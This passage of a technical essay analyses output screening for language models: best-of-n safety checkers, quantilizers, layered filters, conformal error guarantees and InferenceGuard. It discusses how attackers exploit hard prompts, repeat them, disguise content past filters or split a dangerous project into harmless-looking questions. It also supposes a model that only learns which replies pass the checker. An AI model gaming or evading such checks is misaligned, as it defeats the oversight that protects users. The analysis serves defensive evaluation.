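A checker whose scores are unrelated to harm releases harmful replies as often as the base model writes them, and one that tends to score harmful replies higher releases them more often. The np limit is therefore useful mainly when the base model is already very safe. If the model writes one harmful reply in a million, best-of-8 releases at most eight in a million, even if a fault or an attack has reversed the checker's scores.

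The worst case can happen even when the safety checker is accurate on average. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) analyses the arrangement LaMDA used, which removes candidates that fail a safety threshold and then picks among the rest by quality score. Its proof uses a base model with two possible replies, one safe and one unsafe. The unsafe reply gets a safety score just high enough to pass, and it has the higher quality score. The system therefore releases the unsafe reply whenever it is in the pool, so the probability of releasing it is exactly 1 − (1 − p)^n.

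If the unsafe reply comes up once in 1,000 draws and the threshold is 0.5, the safety scores have a root-mean-square error of only about 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. But with 3,000 candidates, the system would release the unsafe reply 95% of the time.

The paper's more general theorem shows that the chance of releasing an unsafe reply approaches 100% as the pool grows, if unsafe replies that pass the filter keep getting quality scores that safe replies almost never reach. This could easily happen with dangerous questions, because a model that scores only quality may rate a full answer as more helpful than a refusal.

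### Prompts on which most candidates fail

Because p varies from prompt to prompt, using its average in the p^n formula overstates how much harm a good checker with a few candidates will remove. Suppose 90% of the base model's replies are harmful on 1% of prompts, and 1% are harmful on the rest. Without screening, 1.89% of all replies are harmful. The table compares this mixture with a base model that has a 1.89% chance of harm on every prompt, using a perfect checker for both.

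| Candidates | Harmful releases, mixed prompts | Harmful releases, identical prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.89% | 1.89% |
| 2 | 0.82% | 0.04% |
| 4 | 0.66% | 0.00001% |
| 8 | 0.43% | less than one in a trillion |

With eight candidates, the perfect checker removes about three quarters of the harm in the mixed case. Almost all the remaining harm comes from the 1% of prompts that are difficult, where 43% of the released replies are harmful.

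Attackers will look for these difficult prompts. If they make up 20% of the prompts in a test where people try to provoke bad replies, the same system will release harmful replies 8.6% of the time, about twenty times as often as in ordinary use. An attacker can also repeat a prompt, and five tries at a difficult one have a 94% chance of getting at least one harmful reply.

If every test prompt had a 12% chance of drawing an unsafe reply from LaMDA, a perfect checker with only two candidates to choose from would have left 1.4% of replies unsafe. The measured figure was 5.4%, even with additional training. This suggests that either the classifier missed many unsafe replies or some prompts drew unsafe replies from most candidates. The published averages are consistent with both explanations.

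To tell these apart, a developer needs several labeled replies to each prompt. These give the pool hit rate for safety, which is the share of prompts with at least one safe candidate. When that rate is low, a better checker doesn't help unless the system can decline to answer. One simple remedy is to add a prewritten refusal to every pool, so that at least one candidate is always safe. But the refusal must rank first to be released, and a score that rewards interesting replies will tend to rank it last.

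### Quantilizers limit how hard a system selects

When a developer doesn't trust the checker, selecting less strongly reduces the possible damage. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a general method for this, the quantilizer, in a 2015 paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced it as an error-tolerant framework for software agents. The concern is that an agent that maximises a goal can cause harm its designers forgot to rule out. For example, an agent whose only task is to make money on the stock market might accidentally cause a crash.

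A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as the replies a base model normally writes. It ranks them by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks at random from that fraction in proportion to the original probabilities. With q = 1/8, a reply in the top eighth becomes eight times as likely, and every other reply becomes impossible. No reply becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so if the original distribution has probability p of producing a harmful reply, the quantilizer's probability is at most p/q, whatever the scores are.

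A system can approximate this by drawing 64 candidates and releasing one at random from the top eight. The pool contains 64p harmful candidates on average, and each has at most a one-in-eight chance of release, so the probability of releasing a harmful reply is at most 8p. The table compares this method with best-of-n on the released reply's average rank among base-model replies and on the limit on harm.

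| Method | Average rank | Limit on harmful releases |
|---|---|---|
| One reply, no selection | 50% | p |
| Best of 8 | 89% | 8p |
| Random choice from the top 8 of 64 | 93% | 8p |
| Best of 64 | 98% | 64p |

Choosing at random from the top 8 of 64 gives the same limit on harm as best-of-8 and a slightly higher average rank, but needs eight times as many candidates. Compared with best-of-64, its average rank is five points lower and its limit on harm is one-eighth as high.

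Choosing at random from the eight highest-scoring replies, instead of releasing the top one, sacrifices more safety when the checker is good. If 90% of the candidates for a prompt are harmful, a perfect checker that picks the best of 64 would release a harmful reply only 0.1% of the time. A random choice from the top eight would release one about 25% of the time, because the pool often contains fewer than eight safe replies. A developer therefore has to decide which is the greater concern, a bad checker or prompts for which the base model produces mostly harmful replies.

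The limit is also relative to the base model's own rate of harm. If one in a million of the base model's replies would cause a disaster, a quantilizer with q = 1/8 might release up to eight in a million, which may be unacceptable. If the base model is harmful half the time, the limit of 8p equals 4, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1.

### The base model is the same afterwards

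Screening replies does not change the base model's tendencies, which is a more basic problem for alignment. Anyone who uses the model without the checker, for instance through an internal tool or a stolen copy, gets harmful replies at the original rate. A developer who reads only the released replies may also conclude that the model has become safer. The rejected candidates are better evidence of the model's tendencies, so it makes sense to keep and study them.

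Selection can't correct a flaw that all the candidates share. If the base model has learned that a dangerous mixture of medicines is safe, eight replies will probably all recommend it, and the checker will pick the best-written one. The conversation can also lead the candidates to make the same error. In a sample conversation, LaMDA correctly said that the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin had never landed on the moon. When the user then asked what he had collected, it answered that he had brought back moon rocks. The question assumes that he collected something, so other candidates may well have made up an object too.

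A checker also judges only the text, and models with very different tendencies can produce the same text. Suppose two base models give the same careful reply to a question about household chemicals. Training has made one avoid harm in general, while the other has only learned which replies pass the checker. Both replies get the same score, even though the models may behave very differently on a task where the checker is weak or absent.

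If the developer also trains the model on the winning replies, the checker's failure to catch some bad replies could become harder to notice over time. The training rewards any reply that passes, including bad ones the checker can't recognise. The number of rejected candidates therefore falls whether the model is learning to write better replies or bad ones that pass.

A filter with much less computing power than the model it screens may also miss harmful content, because the model could in principle express it in a form that takes far more computation to detect. Ball and Gluch (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for some language models no efficient external filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and that filtering outputs is also computationally intractable in some settings.

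### Harm spread over many acceptable replies

Some harms are visible only across many replies. Thoppilan and colleagues give the example of a model that rarely refers to women as CEOs. No single story about a male CEO breaks a rule, so a checker that reads one reply at a time would not reject any of them. DeepMind's researchers likewise found that Sparrow could show biases across its replies even though it had learned to follow the rules.

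Reranking can make such a bias much worse. Suppose 30% of the base model's stories about a CEO make the character a woman, and the checker always scores the versions with a man slightly higher. Best-of-8 would then release a story with a female CEO only when all eight candidates have a female CEO, which happens about once in 15,000 prompts. Each released story would still be acceptable by itself, and the checker's preference could be too small to notice in a single comparison.

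Thoppilan and colleagues note that their safety labels don't capture harms that develop over time, such as a user becoming dependent on the chatbot. Many kind and reasonable replies could each pass the screen but together encourage someone to stop seeing friends.

Someone with a dangerous project can split it into ordinary questions about equipment, chemistry and shipping, and ask them in separate conversations. A checker would need records of many conversations to detect this, which raises privacy problems that a single-reply check avoids. It would also have to infer the questions' combined purpose, and a student might ask all of them for innocent reasons.

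### The case for screening as one layer

Screening is still useful despite these limits, because training is imperfect too and a separate checker can catch some of the mistakes that remain. Suppose a prompt filter misses 20% of harmful requests, the base model answers 10% of those, and an output filter misses 10% of the answers. If these failures are independent, 0.2% of harmful requests succeed, compared with 2% without the output filter.

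A checker is also quick to change. When someone discovers a new way to get harmful answers, a developer can retrain a classifier without changing the base model or risking side effects on its other abilities. The developer can also use records of what the checker blocked to see which prompts most need attention in the next round of training.

An attacker who faces a separate output filter has to get the model to answer and also get the answer past the filter. A disguise that hides the content from the filter may also make the answer less complete or harder to use. Tests of Anthropic's classifiers give some support for this. In an estimated 3,000 hours of attempts on an early version, no tester found a single technique that got the model to answer most of the test questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. The tests covered a narrow set of dangerous subjects, for which a developer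 can describe fairly well what to block.

A layer can prevent much harm without being impossible to break, so Ball and Gluch's result doesn't defeat this argument. The argument's weaker assumption is that the layers fail independently. If one disguise in fifty gets past all three layers (the prompt filter, the model's training and the output filter), then at least 2% of disguised requests succeed, and the earlier estimate of 0.2% is far too low. Testing each layer separately wouldn't reveal these shared failures, so testers have to attack the complete system.

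## Answers released only above a calibrated threshold

A safety threshold like LaMDA's blocks low-scoring replies, but a developer can't tell from the threshold alone how many of the replies that pass are bad. To find out, the developer can label a sample of answers as good or bad and see how the bad ones score. Conformal methods, a family of statistical techniques, use such a sample to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. The guarantee holds even if the base model or the checker is poor, but almost no answers may pass the threshold in that case.

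*Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) applies the idea to whole answers. A predictor scores each answer, the system releases those that score high enough, and a person handles the rest. "Alignment" here means any property the developer wants an answer to have, such as agreement with a radiologist's report.

### From labelled answers to a threshold

The developer sets a limit on the false discovery rate (FDR), which is the expected share of bad answers among those released:

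FDR = average of (bad answers released / answers released)

The average is over repeated draws of labelled examples and new prompts, and a batch with no released answers counts as 0. With a 10% target and 200 answers released, the developer should expect at most about 20 bad ones, although a single batch can contain more.

The procedure has six steps:

1. Have the base model answer prompts that come with reference answers, and label each of its answers good or bad.
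2. Split the labelled answers at random into a training set and a calibration set.
3. Train the predictor on the training set to estimate whether an answer is good.
4. Score the calibration answers and the new, unlabelled answers.
5. For each new answer, count the bad calibration answers that score at least as high. Add 1, then divide by the number of calibration answers plus 1. The result is the answer's p-value, which is low if few bad answers score that well.
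6. Sort the m new answers by p-value, lowest first. Find the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most α × k/m, where α is the target. Release the first k answers.

Suppose there are 499 calibration answers and 500 new ones, and the target is 10%. At some cutoff, 200 new answers and 19 bad calibration answers score high enough. The lowest-scoring of the 200 has a p-value of 20/500, or 0.04, which just meets the limit of 0.1 × 200/500. The two sets are almost the same size and come from the same source, so about 19 of the 200 new answers should be bad.

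With a small calibration set, the system must release either many answers or none, because no p-value can be lower than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration answers. With 30 calibration answers, 500 new ones and a 5% target, it must release at least 323 answers or none. With 600 calibration answers, it can release as few as 17.

The FDR can also be lower than the share of bad answers that users receive. If a system releases nothing in half of its batches, and 20% of the answers it releases in the other half are bad, its FDR is 10%, but 20% of the answers users receive are bad. Gui and colleagues discuss the marginal FDR, which divides the expected number of bad releases by the expected number of releases and would be 20% here. With a 10% FDR, it is therefore reasonable to expect 20 bad answers in 200 only if the number released is fairly stable across batches.

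### How many good answers a strict target withholds

Gui and colleagues tested the method on questions from TriviaQA with two older base models, OPT-13B and LLaMA-2-13B-chat. The base model generated 20 answers to each question. The system decided whether to release the first answer and used the others mainly to measure how consistent the model's answers were. Each test had 500 new questions, and the results are averages over 500 repetitions.

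The FDR stayed within the target for both models, but power, the share of good answers released, differed greatly. At a 5% target, the system released about half of LLaMA's good answers and almost none of OPT's. About a quarter of LLaMA's answers were bad, compared with half of OPT's.

For LLaMA, these figures imply that the system would release about 188 good answers and 10 bad ones from a batch of 500. A person would have to check the other 300 or so, and more than 60% of those would be good.

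Gui and colleagues also tried a rule without calibration. They asked the base model how likely its answer was to be true, and released the answer if the stated probability was at least 1 minus the target. The model was overconfident, so the error rate exceeded the target. The rule also released fewer good answers than the calibrated threshold did. Measures of word overlap among the 20 answers were the most useful inputs to the predictor.

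The second test used chest X-ray reports from a small model that Gui and colleagues had trained for the purpose. In one report, the model described a normal-sized heart as enlarged. The predictor scored that report 0.194, below the cutoff of 0.592, so the system withheld it. The FDR again stayed within the target, but power was lower than for trivia. In both tests, about 500 labelled examples were enough for the method to work well.

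### Promising a set of answers or a shorter text

Other conformal methods change what the user receives. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, keep sampling until a set of answers probably contains an acceptable one. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, remove claims from an answer until the rest is probably true. With a 10% error target, the three promises are:

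| Method | What the user gets | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal Alignment | The original answer or none | On average, at least 90% of released answers are good |
| Conformal language modelling | A set of answers | At least 90% of prompts get a set with an acceptable answer |
| Conformal factuality | A shortened answer | At least 90% of answers contain no false claim |

Quach and colleagues draw one answer at a time and discard it if it is too similar to an earlier one or too improbable. They stop when a confidence score for the whole set reaches a threshold, or after 20 draws. If every draw had a 30% chance of being acceptable, seven draws would be enough for a 90% chance of including an acceptable answer. That 30% would vary between real prompts, so the method tries many combinations of thresholds on labelled prompts and keeps those that pass a statistical test.

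The pool hit rate limits the targets this method can meet. If 20 draws include an acceptable answer for only 85% of prompts, no setting can meet a 90% target, and the method reports failure.

Even when the method succeeds, the user still has to choose an answer from the set. When Gui and colleagues ran it on TriviaQA, more than 40% of the sets had at least four different answers. For nearly 30% of the questions, acceptable answers made up less than a fifth of the set. For a question asking the name of the brothel in *The Best Little Whorehouse in Texas*, the set contained the right answer, "chicken ranch", and three spellings of a wrong one, "Miss Mona's". A reward model could pick one answer from the set, but the guarantee wouldn't apply to that choice.

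Mohri and Hashimoto avoid this choice by returning a single text. GPT-4 splits its answer into claims, as in the knowledge-graph checks of conversational replies. It then scores each claim by how many of five other answers support it. The system removes the claims that score below a cutoff and has GPT-4 join the rest.

To set the cutoff, the system first finds, for each labelled answer, the lowest cutoff at and above which all the false claims are removed. With 49 labelled answers and an 80% target, it uses the 40th lowest of these cutoffs. If a new answer's cutoff is ranked with those 49, it is equally likely to take any of the 50 places, so it falls at or below the chosen one 80% of the time.

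They tested this on 50 prompts from each of three datasets, and labelled the claims themselves.

| Dataset | Answers with no false claim, before | After | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25–30% | about 80% | about half |
| Questions people asked Google | about 78% | about 93% | about a quarter |
| MATH problems | about 75% | about 90% | about 10% |

The system removed the most from the biographies because GPT-4 made up many details about little-known people. For one athlete, it removed every claim and suggested using a search engine, which counts as a success because an empty answer contains nothing false.

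A shortened answer can also be true without being useful. GPT-4 was asked to calculate i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵ and got the middle term wrong. The system removed that step and returned i + i⁻²⁵ + i, which is correct but leaves the user to finish the problem.

### What the labels count as good

These guarantees apply to the labels, which don't always match an answer's quality. In the trivia test, an answer was labeled good if it shared enough words with the reference. LLaMA gave the name of the club in the film *Cabaret* as "Kit Kat Klub", but the reference was "KitKat", so the answer was labeled bad. The predictor scored it above the cutoff, so this correct answer counted as a false discovery.

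Labels that reject some acceptable answers make the system stricter than it needs to be. Quach and colleagues prove that their guarantee still holds with such labels, as long as the labels never accept an unacceptable answer, and the same reasoning applies to the FDR. Labels that accept unacceptable answers break the guarantee. A word-overlap check, for example, would accept "John Quincy Adams" when the reference answer is his father, "John Adams". If 20 of 200 released answers are labeled bad, and 5% of the other 180 are also bad, the true number of bad answers is 29.

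The X-ray labels were even looser. A program called CheXbert converted each report into 14 yes-or-no findings, and a report counted as good if at least 12 matched those of the radiologist's report. A report could miss two conditions, such as pneumonia and a collapsed lung, and still pass. Quach and colleagues required all 14 to match, but CheXbert doesn't distinguish left from right. In one of their examples, a report counted as acceptable even though it put scarring in the wrong lung.

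Gui and colleagues acknowledge that CheXbert can disagree with human judges and suggest using human labels instead. Without human labels, a 1% FDR in this test wouldn't mean that a radiologist would approve 99% of the released reports.

### An average can hide a bad group

The guarantees also hold only on average over prompts. Suppose a hospital releases 200 reports, 180 on common conditions and 20 on rare ones. If 9 of the reports on common conditions and 11 of those on rare conditions are bad, the system meets its 10% target, even though a patient with a rare condition has a 55% chance of getting a bad report.

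Mohri and Hashimoto warn that when a calibration set mixes several subjects or users, the error rate for any one of them can differ greatly from the target. A developer can calibrate each group separately, but this requires many more labels. In the earlier example, with 600 calibration answers and a 5% target, the system could release as few as 17 of 500 new answers. If the developer splits both sets into ten equal groups, the system must release at least 17 of the 50 new answers in a group, or none. People also belong to several groups at once, for instance by language and medical condition, and the number of combinations grows quickly.

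The guarantees of *Conformal Alignment* and conformal factuality also hold on average over calibration sets. A developer normally labels one set and uses it for a long time, so an unlucky draw affects every later answer. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 prompts in half, using one half to set the cutoff and the other to test it. The share of fully correct answers varied across splits with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Quach and colleagues address this by also requiring that a chosen share of calibration sets, at least 95% in their experiments, lead to a rule that meets the target. This makes their method more cautious.

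### Calibrating on the winners of best-of-n

A threshold calibrated on single answers loses its guarantee if the developer later adds best-of-n, because best-of-n favours wrong answers with misleadingly high scores.

Suppose the base model is always right on half of the prompts and always wrong on the other half. A right answer has a 90% chance of scoring above the threshold and a wrong one has a 5% chance, independently for each candidate. The same threshold then gives these results:

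| Candidates | Prompts with a released answer | Share of released answers that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 5% |
| 4 | 59% | 16% |
| 16 | 78% | 36% |
| 64 | 98% | 49% |

With the base model and threshold unchanged, the extra attempts on hard prompts mostly cause the system to release more wrong answers. The same happened with programs when the system kept generating them until one passed the tests.

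The developer can fix this by treating the whole best-of-n system as the model. Gui and colleagues' theorem applies to any fixed model, so the developer can run best-of-16 on the calibration prompts, label the winning answers, and use them to set the threshold. The predictor can stay the same. The new threshold will usually be higher, and if wrong winners score as well as right ones, the system may have to release nothing.

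Changing n, the base model or the reward model then requires new labels. The developer also needs new labels after picking the value of n that releases the most answers from the calibration set, because that value may have done best by chance. Instead, the developer can choose n using separate data, or use a test that corrects for multiple comparisons, as Quach and colleagues do for their thresholds.

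Smaller changes can have a similar effect. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) examines eight small language models on four datasets, varying the temperature (how random the sampling is) and the numerical precision of the parameters. Tests that used the same settings for calibration and deployment substantially overstated how reliable the models would be after these settings changed. The experiments didn't include best-of-n, but developers may also change the number of candidates after calibration.

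### When the prompts change

Conformal guarantees require new prompts to be exchangeable with the calibration prompts, meaning that shuffling the two together would make no statistical difference. Random samples from one stable stream of prompts meet this condition, but it may fail if users start asking different questions, even if the system stays the same.

If only the mix of subjects changes, a developer can give more weight to calibration prompts that resemble the new ones. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) measures this resemblance by comparing the prompts' meanings. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, its answer sets included the right answer more reliably than the standard method's when the subjects changed.

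Weighting the calibration examples reduces how much information they carry. Suppose 10% of 500 calibration prompts are medical but half of the new ones are. Each medical example then needs nine times the weight of each non-medical one, and the 500 examples carry about as much information as 180 equally weighted ones. If the calibration set contains no medical prompts, weighting can't help.

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) develops an adaptive version of conformal factuality. One test compares how far the adaptive and original versions deviate from an 80% target on long answers. A smaller average deviation would be useful, but it wouldn't be a guarantee for each prompt.

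Users who change their prompts in response to the system are harder to handle. Someone whose question gets no answer may rephrase it until the system releases one, and an attacker can look for prompts on which the predictor is overconfident. Quach and colleagues explicitly exclude conversations in which later prompts depend on earlier ones, and reweighting by subject doesn't solve the problem.

Online statistical methods tighten the threshold after each error and loosen it slightly after each success. They can keep the long-run error rate near a target even when the prompts change unexpectedly. But the developer must find out soon after each release whether the answer was good, which is difficult for medical advice and often impossible for a harmful request.

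Conformal Alignment also doesn't suit live chat, because its threshold depends on a whole batch of new answers. A hospital can hold a day's reports until the batch is complete, but a chatbot has to answer each user immediately. Gui and colleagues leave the case where answers arrive one at a time to future work.

### "Almost surely safe" by a learned measure

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes InferenceGuard, a system with a different kind of guarantee, which covers each reply and doesn't need new prompts to resemble old ones. The paper is from a different group than the one that built RHO. In mathematics, "almost surely" means with probability 1.

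InferenceGuard selects among partial replies as the base model writes them. Each reply starts with a safety budget, and a cost function subtracts an amount for every unsafe fragment. With a budget of 1 and costs of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the remaining budget falls to 0.7, then 0.3, then −0.2. Once the budget runs out, the reply gets an infinite penalty. (The full version also discounts later costs.)

In the safety theorem, a reply that exhausts the budget has an infinite penalty. Any probability above zero of such a reply makes the average penalty infinite, so a way of writing replies with a finite average penalty has zero probability of exhausting the budget. Ji and colleagues also prove that this still holds when a system works with the base model's internal representations instead of its text. They can therefore train a small network, the critic, to predict from a partial reply how the rest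 is likely to turn out.

The theorem depends on the cost function, which Ji and colleagues assume is available. In their experiments, this function is a language model. If that model gives dangerous instructions a cost of 0, the budget stays full and the reply is "almost surely safe" by definition. The proof therefore guarantees that replies stay within the limit on learned cost, but people could still consider them harmful.

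It also applies only to a method with a finite average cost. On some prompts, the base model may never write a reply within the budget, and even when it could, a search through a limited number of partial replies may not find one. In practice, InferenceGuard replaces the infinite penalty with a large finite one.

The measured safety rates were 91.04% with Alpaca-7B as the base model and 100% with Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training. About 9% of the replies in the first test were unsafe despite the theorem. The perfect score in the second doesn't establish that the probability of a safe reply is 1, because even 1,000 safe replies in a row would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

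A developer could have people label a sample of InferenceGuard's replies to measure how often its cost function misses harm. That rate would again be an average over prompts like those in the sample.
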